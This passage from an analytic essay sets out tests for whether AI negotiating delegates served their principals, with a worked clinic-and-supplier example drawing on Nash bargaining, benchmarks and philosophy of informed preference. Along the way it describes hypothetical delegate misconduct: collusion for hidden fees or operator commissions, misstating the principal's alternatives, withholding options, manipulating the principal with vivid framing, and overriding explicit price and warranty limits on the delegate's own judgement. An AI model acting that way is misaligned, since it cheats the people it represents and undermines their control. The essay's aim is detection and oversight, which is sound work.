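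The principals' average surplus is still 25 in the sell-out deal, since only the price has changed. If the price is fixed, however, delegates who score surplus on unequal scales can lower the average. Suppose a purchasing rule sets the price at 105, and the clinic's delegate counts each unit of surplus as 4 points while the supplier's counts it as 1. With early delivery and a short warranty, the delegates earn 100 + 25 = 125 points together. With a long warranty, the clinic's surplus is 30 and the supplier's is 10, which earns the delegates 120 + 10 = 130 points, so they choose the long warranty. The result is Pareto-optimal at that price, but the average surplus falls from 25 to 20.

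If the delegates use the same scale as their principals, they are certain to maximise the principals' average surplus. But the traded, lopsided and sell-out deals all have an average of 25, so delegates that care only about the average have no reason to prefer any of them. The clinic therefore needs to know how the two delegates weigh one side's gain against the other's, not just that its own delegate is loyal, skilled and cooperative.

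It isn't obvious what those weights would be for artificial agents. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that utility and welfare may have no ordinary meaning for software, and use the terms to describe the preferences its behaviour reveals. The weights could come from the principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, but neither source guarantees that the weights are fair.

### Language, instructions and intervention

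The models also leave out much of what happens when AI delegates bargain. In a delegation game, an offer, a bluff and a statement of priorities are all just actions with payoffs. Two delegates that tell each other which terms matter most can discover a package neither had considered, but players in a delegation game choose from existing options. Collective capability would show that the delegates had done better, but not whether they did so by sharing the order of their priorities or by revealing the least their principals would accept. If the clinic's delegate revealed that, the supplier could use it in their next negotiation.

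The models also assume that every principal has a definite value for each outcome. Real instructions are incomplete, and the delegate has to guess the rest. A delegate that underestimates what early delivery is worth to the clinic would lose points for individual alignment because its preferences differ from the clinic's. So would a delegate that plays down early delivery because its operator earns more from late shipments. The two delegates could score the same, but only the disloyal one could meet the definition of collusion against a principal.

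The scores are also hard to measure. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment easier to estimate than capability, but they assumed that an observer could see how much each delegate and principal valued the outcomes. The clinic can't look up how much its delegate values each outcome. To estimate capability, the observer would also have to see the delegates acting both separately and together.

The alignment score also counts deals that the delegates would never sign. This keeps it separate from their skill, but a delegate could score close to 1 by agreeing with the clinic about almost all of a thousand possible deals, and still choose the one that pays its operator whenever that deal was available.

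Sourbut and colleagues assume that principals can't act after delegating, and they don't consider how principals might choose delegates strategically in response to each other. A clinic that could reject the contract would refuse the fee deal, because a surplus of 6 is below its floor. Delegates who expected this would have to seek their fees in a deal that both principals would accept. For example, they could sign the plain deal and take 4 from each side, leaving each principal with 11.

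## Comparing a deal with each principal's alternatives

Whether a surplus of 11 is a good result for the clinic depends on the alternative it is compared with. It is slightly better than walking away, but worse than the 15 the clinic would have received from the plain deal without the hidden fees, or the 25 from the traded deal.

Three comparisons from different fields are useful. Negotiation textbooks tell people to compare a deal with their best alternative to it. Economists check whether another deal would make one side better off without hurting the other. Agency law requires a delegate to act only for its principal, which suggests comparing the deal with what a loyal delegate would have achieved. Combining the three to classify deals between AI delegates is a proposal.

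### The three formulas

Let *u* be a principal's surplus from the deal and *b* its floor. A deal passes the **floor comparison** if, for each principal,

*u* ≥ *b*.

The clinic's floor is 10 and the sell-out deal gives it 9, so that deal fails.

A deal passes the **dominance comparison** if no other available deal gives one principal more and the other at least as much. The clinic and the supplier can agree on any price, so there is a shortcut. The best package creates a total surplus of 50, and a deal passes only if

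*u*(clinic) + *u*(supplier) = 50.

If the total is lower, the delegates could switch to the best package and choose a price that leaves both principals better off. If the price can't change, this shortcut doesn't work, and an auditor has to compare the available deals one by one.

A deal passes the **loyal-delegate comparison** if, for each principal,

*u* ≥ *L* − *t*,

where *L* is what the principal would have got from an equally skilled delegate bargaining only for that principal, and *t* is a tolerance for ordinary variation.

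*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, scores deals in a similar way, as (*v* − *r*)/(*v*\* − *r*), where *v* is the deal's value to the principal, *r* is the principal's limit and *v*\* is the best value a faithful agent could reach. If *v*\* is 25 for the clinic, the traded deal scores 1 and the lopsided deal scores (12 − 10)/(25 − 10), or 0.13. Liu can calculate *v*\* exactly because the other side in the benchmark follows a script. The supplier's delegate has no script, so the clinic needs a theory of how two capable bargainers would divide the gains.

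Tax authorities have a comparable problem when two companies in the same group trade with each other, since the group can set whatever price lowers its tax bill. Under OECD guidelines (2022), authorities should compare the terms with those independent companies would have agreed in similar circumstances. Independent companies have opposing interests, so their contracts normally reflect what both want. Companies under common control may lack those opposing interests, as may two delegates with the same operator.

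### What a loyal delegate would have achieved

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), derived a division of gains from a few general assumptions:

- The parties leave no joint gain unclaimed.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Measuring one side's gains in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Removing deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it either.

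The only solution that satisfies all four is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their floors. For the clinic and the supplier, this means maximising

(*u*(clinic) − 10) × (*u*(supplier) − 10).

Their combined gain can be at most 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, and the product of their gains is largest when each gets half. The loyal-delegate value *L* is therefore 10 + 15 = 25 for both. The traded deal achieves this, with a product of 15 × 15 = 225. The formula makes sense only for deals above both floors. The fee deal leaves each side 4 below its floor, so multiplying −4 by −4 would give it a misleading score of 16.

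Roth (1977) showed in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the first assumption can be replaced by a requirement that both sides gain from agreeing. His result applies to a rule that satisfies the other assumptions in every possible negotiation. A single deal can leave both principals above their floors and still be wasteful, as the plain deal is, so the dominance comparison is still needed.

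Other solutions can give different values of *L*. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each side's gain should be proportional to the most it could hope for. In the original example, this also gives each principal 25. But suppose the clinic can't pay more than 110, so the supplier can gain at most 20 over its floor, while the clinic could still gain 30. Nash's solution remains 25 each, because the limit rules out only deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution divides the gain of 30 in a ratio of three to two, so the clinic gets 28 and the supplier 22.

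Differences in skill also move the line. Zhu and colleagues use a statistical model in which a negotiator's expected share of the gain is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)),

where *x* is the difference in skill between the two sides, adjusted for their roles and for who speaks first. If *x* is zero, the expected share is 50%. If the supplier's delegate is good enough to take 60%, *L* falls to 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 for the clinic.

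Since both of these changes move *L* by 3, a tolerance of 3 seems reasonable for a single deal. It would still let a disloyal delegate take a little. If the price of the traded deal rose from 105 to 108, the clinic would lose $3,000 and the deal would still pass. An auditor with records of many similar deals could use a smaller tolerance for the average, because averaging tends to cancel out random variation but not a regular overcharge.

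### Results for the six deals

| Deal | Surplus (clinic, supplier) | Floor comparison | Dominance comparison | Loyal-delegate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15, 15 | Pass | Fail | Fail: both 10 short |
| Traded | 25, 25 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Padded | 18, 22 | Pass | Fail | Fail: clinic 7 short |
| Lopsided | 12, 38 | Pass | Pass | Fail: clinic 13 short |
| Sell-out | 9, 41 | Fail: clinic 1 short | Pass | Fail: clinic 16 short |
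| Fee | 6, 6 | Fail: both 4 short | Fail | Fail: both 19 short |

Only the traded deal passes everything. The supplier is also 3 short in the padded deal, but that is within the tolerance.

The loyal-delegate comparison catches every bad deal in the table, but the other two comparisons are worth keeping because they need fewer assumptions. The clinic can check its own floor without knowing anything about the supplier, and the sell-out deal fails that check under any theory of fair division. The dominance comparison needs both principals' figures but no view about who deserves what. It also catches some deals that the tolerance would let through, such as one that gives each principal 22 and wastes the remaining 6.

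The lopsided deal is the only one whose classification depends entirely on *L*, so the choice of benchmark matters most there. American courts have faced a similar problem in patent cases, where experts estimate the royalty that two companies would have negotiated. One appeals court rejected an estimate that started from Nash's equal split and adjusted it to 45/55, because the expert hadn't shown that Nash's assumptions fit the companies.

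### Patience and the line between the deals

Patience can change *L* much more than skill can. If waiting hurts the clinic much more than the supplier, even a loyal delegate will have to concede more. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes a case where the reduction is 60% for the buyer and 10% for the seller. At those rates, a clinic that made the first offer would get (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or about 16%, of the gain of 30, and *L* would be just under 15. The lopsided deal's 12 would then be within the tolerance, so the clinic would have no grounds for complaint.

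The clinic should therefore ask whether the delegate's impatience reflected the clinic's real cost of delay or the delegate's instructions. The study distinguishes the two, and an operator can change the instructions without changing anything about the principal's business. Patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in profit shares that the study's design could explain. A few more rounds between AI delegates would cost the clinic almost nothing, unless people had to review each one. Without such review, 25 remains the right benchmark, and a delegate that behaved as though every round were expensive would have cost the clinic money.

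Instead of relying on theory, auditors could run the same negotiation many times with the same models and no side benefits. This would be closer to the definition of the loyal-delegate comparison, but it would build the models' habits into the benchmark. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired models from the same company and found that buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Those shares would put *L* at 22, 25 and 31 in the clinic's example. With two of Alibaba's models, the traded deal would look like a loss of 6 for the clinic, even though nobody had cheated it. Repeated runs are better at showing that delegates have departed from their usual behaviour than at showing that their usual behaviour is fair.

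### When the alternatives are uncertain

People rarely know exactly what they could get elsewhere. Suppose the clinic has a 60% chance of a good offer from the other dealer, which would give it a surplus of 14, and a 40% chance of a poor one, which would give it 4, for an average of 10. If the clinic accepts the lopsided deal and later learns that the other dealer would have made the good offer, it will wish it had waited. But the fair time to judge the delegates is when they signed, and at that point the deal's surplus of 12 was better than the average of 10 from waiting.

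The value of the alternative should also reflect its risk. The OECD notes that independent companies consider differences in risk when they compare their options. A clinic that can't go without a machine might value the uncertain offer at 8 rather than 10.

When the floor is hard to pin down, it helps to test a range. The plain, padded and traded deals leave the clinic above its floor wherever that lies between 4 and 14. The other three leave it above its floor at one end of the range and below it at the other. The fee deal fails the comparison anyway, because it also leaves the supplier below its floor of 10. The loyal-delegate comparison is less sensitive. Under Nash's solution,

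*L*(clinic) = 25 + (*b*(clinic) − *b*(supplier))/2,

so an error in the clinic's floor has only half as much effect on *L*. With the supplier's floor at 10, *L* for the clinic ranges from 22 to 27. The lopsided deal is between 10 and 15 short, and fails throughout.

A principal's limit can also change during the bargaining. In 30% of the situations Liu designed, the principal tightens its limit at the third turn. A delegate that then signs a deal meeting only the old limit breaches its duty of loyalty.

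### How delegates can change the alternatives

A more serious objection is that delegates can influence the floor the clinic later judges them by. Suppose the clinic's floor drops from 10 to 0 because its delegate lets the other dealer's offer expire. The sell-out deal, worth 9, now passes the floor comparison. *L* also falls from 25 to 20, so the loss on the loyal-delegate comparison shrinks.

The delegate could achieve something similar by understating the clinic's alternative. If it tells the clinic that the other dealer's machine would bring a surplus of only 5, a surplus of 9 will look acceptable. Overstating the alternative to the supplier may be dishonest, but it isn't disloyal, because it helps the clinic. If the supplier believes that the clinic's floor is 20, Nash's solution gives the clinic 30 instead of 25.

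The floor should therefore be the value at signing of the best alternative a loyal delegate would have kept open. Real market changes then affect the floor, but an offer that the delegate carelessly or deliberately let lapse still counts at its original value. Neither delegate's statements about the alternative change the floor. The clinic can protect itself by getting a quote from the other dealer before the bargaining starts and recording when it expires.

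One party can also make the other's alternative worse. Nash's 1950 paper covered only situations in which neither party could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to threats. Suppose the supplier can commit to a step that would lower its own payoff by 2 and the clinic's by 6 if the talks failed. The floors fall to 8 for the supplier and 4 for the clinic, and the combined gain rises to 38. Splitting that gain equally gives the supplier 27 and the clinic 23. The supplier gets 2 more than it would have without the threat because the threat worsens the clinic's alternative more than its own.

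If the clinic's delegate could do nothing about the threat, *L* should be 23, and the clinic has lost 2 to a tough opponent. If the delegate helped to arrange the threat, *L* should stay at 25.

### How much searching to expect

The dominance comparison depends on which deals count as available. Someone can nearly always think of a better contract in hindsight, and a delegate shouldn't have to consider every possible one. The clinic and the supplier have only four combinations of delivery and warranty, so their delegates have little excuse for missing the best one. Missing the best deal is easier to excuse when a contract has 100 terms.

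The test in the OECD's guidelines is whether any option "realistically available" was clearly more attractive. A similar test for delegates would include the offers they received, the packages they discussed and any simple changes a competent negotiator would have tried. A better deal should also be worth the cost of finding it. If checking whether early delivery was possible would cost each principal 12, a gain of 10 each wouldn't justify the check.

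Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests delegates against this kind of standard by comparing each step a delegate takes with the step a simple "reasonable agent" program would take in the same position. The program gathers the relevant information, opens with a proposal that favours its principal, and concedes only after exhausting better options.

The typical behavior of current AI agents shouldn't set the standard for what is reasonable, because a delegate that never looked at a second offer would then meet it. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI agents often took the first proposal they received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions, and the lowest rate was 60%, for GPT-4.1.

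### When loyal delegates reach no deal

If the talks fail, each principal is left with 10. That passes the floor comparison but is 15 less than each would get under Nash's solution. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that even loyal delegates can miss a worthwhile deal when each has private information. Nash's solution assumes that both sides know everything relevant, so it sets too high a standard for such cases.

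*L* should then be what loyal delegates could expect given what each of them knew. Allowing for their limited knowledge doesn't always lower *L* by much. The ideal bargainers in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* always agree within two rounds and lose almost none of the available profit except through delay, even though the buyer keeps its demand secret. Both sides know that the goods cost 30 to make and sell for 60, so they know that some profitable trade exists. A failed negotiation is easier to excuse when neither side can be sure of that.

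Sometimes no acceptable deal exists. Liu built 10% of the benchmark's scenarios this way, and an agent succeeds in them only by walking away.

### Losses repaid in later deals

The clinic's delegate might accept 118 for this machine because the supplier has promised to sell the clinic another one at 92. The clinic would be 13 below *L* on the first deal and 13 above it on the second. The OECD lets tax authorities assess a transaction as part of a wider set of related ones. We can do the same for delegates by adding up *u* − *L* across the related deals, giving less weight to gains that are distant or unlikely. If the clinic has only a 50% chance of needing a second machine, the promise is worth 6.5, and the clinic is still 6.5 short.

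The repayment has to go to the same principal. An operator whose delegates represent hundreds of clinics could let one clinic overpay so that another gets a discount. The operator's average would look fair, but the first clinic would have paid for the second clinic's discount. The promise should also be on record when the delegates sign the first deal, since otherwise a delegate could explain any loss by pointing to future goodwill.

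Existing tests rarely cover these arrangements. Microsoft treats every task as a separate encounter but acknowledges that a delegate may be right to push less hard when its principal values the relationship.

### Outcomes and conduct

All three comparisons classify outcomes. If a deal fails one of them, a principal has lost something, but the cause could be disloyalty, poor judgement, missing information or a stronger opponent.

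One of Liu's experiments shows how an agent can get its principal a poor deal without colluding. A simple rule-based agent that bargained carefully and kept its principal's limit private scored 0.70 on average. Liu then added a single sentence in which the agent revealed the limit, and left its strategy unchanged. The score fell to zero because the scripted opponent offered exactly the limit and made no concessions. Each of those deals would pass the floor comparison, and the agent gained nothing from its principal's loss. The opponent was deliberately harsh, and Liu notes that AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the same mistake would usually do less harm in practice.

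Good terms don't prove that a delegate behaved properly either. Across the 17 models Liu tested, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of duty. Some breaches, such as accepting an offer without asking for the required approval, need not make the terms worse.

Microsoft scores the outcome and the process separately for this reason. A delegate with a good result and a careless process counts as "lucky", and one with a poor result and a careful process counts as "ineffective". In its price negotiations, every model got almost none of the available gain, although GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of tasks while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently in roughly 90%. The buyers' losses looked much the same across models, and nobody had offered the delegates anything for causing them.

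## What each principal would choose if fully informed

The comparisons with each principal's alternatives depend on figures for what the terms are worth, such as 30 for early delivery and 5 for a long warranty. The clinic supplied those figures and could be wrong about them. If it has overlooked something important, it may reject a deal it would have chosen had it known the facts, or be pleased with one it would have refused.

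### Why instructions aren't enough

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows the instruction and buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller hadn't thought to rule out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. People can't tell an agent in advance what to choose from every possible set of options, just as they can't write a contract that covers every situation.

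Ellis and Huang tested how well people can explain what they want. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 given only a person's instructions predicted 71% of the new choices, and a copy given only the person's earlier choices predicted 74%. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions.

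Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the full record of choices, so the participants could have written better ones. Many also misjudged which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two agents, participants chose the more accurate one about as often as they would have by guessing.

Past choices can mislead a delegate too. If the clinic bought short warranties with its last five machines, it may have no use for long ones, or it may not have known what they were worth. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices that people have faced. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour alone. The observer also has to make assumptions about how people ought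 to choose.

A delegate may also control what its principal knows. Hadfield and Koh discuss AI agents that selectively recommend products to people who make the final decision. In one model they cite, this helps buyers by pushing a monopolist's price down, but a delegate could use the same method against its principal. If the delegate shows the clinic only the plain and padded deals, the clinic will sincerely prefer the padded one, which gives it 18 instead of 15, without knowing that the traded deal exists.

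### Choosing with all the relevant facts

One aim for AI that *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* considers is to do what a person would want if they were rational and informed. A narrower version is enough for judging a contract. A fully informed principal would choose deal *x* over deal *y* if

E[*u*(*x*) | *F*] > E[*u*(*y*) | *F*].

Here *x* and *y* are complete deals, including their prices, and *u* measures how well a result serves the principal's own aims. *F* is all the facts that affect how the two deals would turn out for the principal. E is the average over whatever those facts leave uncertain. This is the standard expected utility formula from economics, and using it to judge delegates' deals is part of the proposed criteria.

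An uninformed principal chooses the same way, but with its current beliefs in place of *F*. The test corrects those beliefs but does not change *u*.

Even a fully informed clinic can't know when it signs whether the machine will break down. If there is a 10% chance of a breakdown that would cost the clinic 50, a warranty against it is worth 5. As with the other dealer's uncertain offer, only the facts on the day of signing count, although the choice of date is disputable.

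Correcting a person's false belief is different from changing what they want. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post about what people would want if they knew more, describes someone about to drink a glass of bleach in the belief that it is water. An AI that knows it is bleach could work out what the person would choose with the same values but without the false belief, and would then hand over a glass of water.

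*On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If Denny imagined those lives more vividly, Denny would donate the money, without any change in beliefs about what the donation would achieve.

A delegate could exploit this by describing a breakdown in the middle of a patient's treatment so vividly that the clinic agrees to pay 20 for a warranty worth 5. The clinic would have changed its mind without learning anything about how likely a breakdown is or what it would cost, so its new choice would be no better informed than its old one.

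### A grant the purchasing office didn't know about

Suppose a public fund has begun to pay 15 towards any long warranty a clinic buys, and the clinic's purchasing office hasn't heard about it. The long warranty is then worth 5 + 15 = 20 to the clinic. The rival supplier doesn't offer one, so the clinic's alternative is still worth 10.

| Deal | Clinic's surplus without the grant | Clinic's surplus with the grant | Supplier's surplus |
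|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Traded | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Padded, at 117 | 18 | 33 | 22 |
| Padded, at 122 | 13 | 28 | 27 |
| Fee | 6 | 21 | 6 |

The padded deal now gives the clinic 100 + 30 + 20 − 117 = 33, and the supplier still gets 22. The clinic would choose the padded deal and the supplier would choose the traded one, so neither deal dominates the other. An auditor who used the purchasing office's figures would have called the warranty a waste and might have suspected someone of earning a commission on it.

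The grant also makes a better deal possible. The long warranty costs the supplier 15 and is worth 20 to the clinic, so including it raises the maximum total surplus from 50 to 55. If the price of the padded deal rises to 122, both principals do better than in the traded deal. Delegates who settled on the traded deal would be to blame for missing this only if they should have known about the grant.

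The extra surplus comes from the fund. Subtracting the fund's 15 leaves the padded package with a surplus of 40, compared with 50 for the traded one. The fund should decide whether long warranties are worth subsidising.

Delegates aren't loyal just because a lucky fact makes their deal turn out better, either. With the grant, the fee deal gives the clinic 21, more than the plain deal does. But the clinic would have had 25 if its delegate hadn't agreed to a fee of 4, and the supplier is still below its floor. If the delegates had added the warranty to the padded deal only to earn a commission, the clinic would have lost nothing but would still have good reason to replace its delegate.

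A fully informed principal can also reject a deal that looked good. Suppose building work will keep the clinic from installing the machine until after the late delivery date, so early delivery is worth nothing to it. The traded deal then leaves the clinic with 100 − 105 = −5, while the plain deal still gives it 15. If the clinic's delegate had seen the builders' schedule and kept quiet, the purchasing office might have approved the traded deal.

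### Why the options have to be stated

A principal that knew everything would also know the other side's floor, so the two principals would insist on different prices. In the original example, without the grant, a clinic that knew the supplier would settle for a surplus of 10 would demand early delivery at a price of 90 and keep a surplus of 40. A supplier that knew the clinic's floor would demand a price of 120 and also keep 40.

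Together the principals would demand 80, but the best package creates only 50. Every possible deal would give at least one principal less than its informed demand and so fail the test. Even the traded deal would fail, so the test couldn't distinguish good delegates from bad ones.

If the principals gave their delegates these demands as instructions, they would get no deal and each would be left with 10. Hadfield and Koh see this as a real danger with AI. It has long been known that sending a delegate who is less eager to agree can be an advantage, and AI agents' preferences may be easier to choose than those of human agents. If each principal picks a tougher delegate to beat the other's, the result could be a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus. A principal may therefore have exaggerated its instructions to get a better deal, which is another reason not to treat them as a record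 of what it wants.

Comparing stated options avoids the problem. At a price of 105, the early machine with a short warranty gives the clinic 25 whatever the supplier's floor is, although knowing that floor would help the clinic decide how much to ask for.

The two principals' choices still have to be combined, because the clinic will always prefer a price of 90 to one of 105. The floor and dominance comparisons can combine them by using what each principal would choose if informed instead of the figures it supplied. Without the grant, the results are the same as before, so only the loyal-delegate comparison can show that the clinic got too little in the lopsided deal.

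The list of options can be the one used for the dominance comparison, plus both principals' alternatives. The delegates shouldn't be the only ones who choose what goes on it, because they could leave out a deal that would reveal their collusion.

### Informed desire in philosophy

Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and other philosophers have used informed preferences to answer the broader question of what makes something good for a person. They looked to what people would want if they were better informed, because people can want things that would be bad for them and fail to want things they would enjoy. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Similarly, someone who has never tried pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

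In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires by bringing the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly, to see which desires survive. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he accepted that people can't keep every feature of their options equally in mind at once, but thought they should come as close as they can.

In 1986, Railton added the step of asking what a fully informed and rational version of a person, A+, would want the actual person, A, to want in A's actual circumstances (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why this step seemed necessary with the example of a labourer with little education. A fully informed version of the labourer might have discovered the joy of proving theorems and want to work on a hard mathematical problem,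 but that doesn't make working on it good for the actual labourer.

Similarly, an expert might want the most advanced machine for their own use but advise a clinic with two nurses to buy a simpler one.

David Enoch objected in 2005 that theories like these have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. In his analogy, as Sobel recounts it, repairing a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. But if people's desires are what make things good for them, there is no separate truth that better information could help those desires match.

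Sobel replies that a desire based on a mistake isn't a desire for the thing as it is. A purchasing office that turns down the long warranty because it thinks the warranty is worth 5 is rejecting a warranty without a grant, when the one on offer comes with a grant. For delegates, there is also a more practical answer. The clinic sent its delegate to serve the clinic's aims, and false beliefs get in the way of those aims, whatever the right theory of a good life is.

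A second group of critics doubted that anyone could be fully informed. David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all published versions of this objection between 1988 and 1995. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the approach unworkable. In one of his examples, you would need to know what each first kiss you might have had would be like in order to compare them, but after one you could no longer experience another as a first kiss.

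Rosati argued that the same difficulty affects whole lives. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness". Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but does not prove that it is impossible.

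Rosati also argued that people might not care what their informed selves would want. In Norlin's analogy, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would like it.

### Which objections apply to a purchase

The objection about incompatible experiences has little force when a clinic is buying a machine. Norlin points out that eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change your tastes. Similarly, reading about a grant doesn't change what kind of buyer the clinic is, and the clinic can compare two warranties without experiencing both. It needs the costs, dates and failure rates for a few deals.

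*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which require complete information and unlimited mental ability, from "informed" ones, which require accurate information and careful judgement. The amount of information someone needs can vary with the choice. A fully informed preference between stated deals is closer to Fumagalli's "informed" kind, because it requires only the facts relevant to those deals.

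Rosati's objection about what people care about mostly doesn't apply either, because the test keeps the principal's aims fixed. Both objections are more serious when a deal could change the principal. Someone whose delegate negotiates a job in another country may value different things after living there, and it isn't clear whether the test should use their present or future values.

Brandt's concession about limited attention does apply to business deals. Few people could keep 100 contract terms in mind and compare them fairly with another 100. Valuing the terms one by one helps only if they don't affect each other.

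Organisations face another difficulty, because their members may want different things. Suppose three departments of the clinic rank the deals like this:

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Plain | Traded | Padded |
| Clinical staff | Traded | Padded | Plain |
| Maintenance | Padded | Plain | Traded |

Two of the clinic's three departments prefer the plain deal to the traded deal, two prefer the traded deal to the padded deal, and two prefer the padded deal to the plain deal. Whichever deal the clinic picks, a majority would rather have another. More facts may not resolve this if the departments disagree about what matters. The clinic has to settle its priorities, for instance by putting a value on each term, before anyone can say what it would choose if informed.

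Becoming informed also takes effort. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study people who must make an effort to find out what a product is worth to them. They propose asking people to predict a survey's average answer before completing it, and paying them well for accuracy. Since the predictions are more accurate if people learn about the product first, the payments encourage them to do so.

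Under favourable conditions, this procedure reveals the average value that informed people would place on the product. An operator with thousands of clinics could use it to estimate what a long warranty is worth to a typical clinic. The average wouldn't show whether a particular clinic qualified for a grant, so the operator would still have to ask that clinic.

### Principals who care about the other side

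The clinic may care about more than its own surplus. It might want a local supplier to stay in business, or feel uncomfortable driving too hard a bargain. Sobel notes that most theories of informed desire allow for wants that don't serve a person's own good, since otherwise nobody could knowingly make a sacrifice. The test for delegates should count these wants. A clinic that knows all the figures and chooses to pay 118 to support its supplier hasn't been betrayed.

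Concern for fairness can change which deals dominate others. Suppose the supplier counts each unit of difference between the two surpluses as a loss of 0.6. The lopsided deal has a difference of 26, so it is worth 38 − 0.6 × 26 = 22.4 to the supplier. The traded deal gives both sides equal surplus, so it is still worth 25 to the supplier. Both principals would then choose the traded deal, so a change in price alone can be a Pareto improvement when a principal cares about fairness.

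A clinic with the same attitude would willingly pay more in the grant case. It would value the padded deal at 33 − 0.6 × 11 = 26.4 if the price were 117, and at 28 − 0.6 × 1 = 27.4 if the price were 122. It would need to know the supplier's surplus to make this choice, so the other side's figures are relevant to a principal who cares about fairness, but not to one who cares only about its own result.

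Some principals may instead want the other side to suffer. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that count towards welfare. Fumagalli reports that others disagree, on the grounds that what is good for a person and what is morally right are separate questions. A test of a delegate's loyalty has to count malice, because a delegate that ignored it would not have done what its principal wanted. This doesn't mean a delegate should carry out a malicious instruction.

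A delegate could also use generosity as an excuse. If it had agreed to 118 in return for a favour to its operator, it could say that the clinic would have wanted to be kind to the supplier. As with promises of future discounts, the clinic should accept this explanation only if a record from before the deal supports it, such as the clinic's own instruction or purchasing policy.

### When a delegate claims to know better

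Suppose the purchasing office has set a maximum price of 110 and told its delegate not to buy a long warranty. The delegate learns about the grant and signs the padded deal at 117. The delegate has broken two clear instructions, even though the clinic ends up with 33, more than the traded deal would have given it, and would have chosen the padded deal if it had known the facts.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* draws on American law for an agent's duties, which include being loyal, being candid with its principal, and staying within its actual authority. The benchmark gives each agent two limits, which separate the offers it may accept alone from those it has to ask about. By that standard, a delegate that discovers the grant should tell the clinic and ask for new instructions.

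If the supplier won't wait, the delegate could stay within its instructions and keep the better deal available by signing the traded deal at 105 with an option to add the long warranty for 17. Once the office confirms the grant, it can take up the option, which would leave the clinic with 28 and the supplier with 27.

Predictions of a principal's informed choices aren't yet reliable enough to replace asking the principal. The better of Ellis and Huang's two methods got about a quarter of people's choices wrong, even though the options were simple lotteries with known odds. An operator that earned a commission on warranties would also have a reason to favour predictions that clinics wanted them.

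Fumagalli notes that critics such as Robert Sugden think theories of informed preference lead to unjustified paternalism. Shemmer argues that an informed self should give only advice that could in principle be justified to the actual person, or to someone the person has good reason to trust, because any other advice would be an imposition.

The risk is greatest when a delegate appeals to something deeper than the principal's words or behaviour. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes stated and revealed preferences from "deep" preferences, which would best satisfy a person's deepest values and commitments. If deep preferences conflict with the other two, developers would need to impose rules they hadn't learned from the user. The user could then do little to show that the developers were wrong.

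AI models already differ in how much weight they give to instructions. Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow a person's written instructions when they conflicted with that person's past choices. A principal may therefore get a more or less obedient delegate depending on which company trained it, without having asked for either.

A delegate that thinks its principal would choose differently if informed should have to state the fact its principal doesn't know. For example, a purchasing office can check with a phone call whether a public fund will pay 15 towards a long warranty. But if the delegate says "You would value the warranty more if you thought about it properly", the office has nothing to check, and the delegate should follow its original instructions.

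## Whether to ask the principal before or after the bargaining

A principal's informed choice can change while the delegates are still bargaining, even if its aims stay the same. Before the talks begin, the clinic and the supplier both prefer two open delegates (a surplus of 25 each) to two guarded ones (15 each). Suppose they agree that both delegates will be open, and the supplier's delegate reveals its figures first. The clinic could now raise its surplus from 25 to 38 by having its own delegate become guarded and hold out for a price of 92.

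Suppose the clinic's delegate keeps to the agreement and signs at 105. The delegate did its job if we go by what the clinic wanted at the start, but if we go by what the clinic wanted midway, it gave away 13, as much as the clinic loses in the lopsided deal.

### The litigation game

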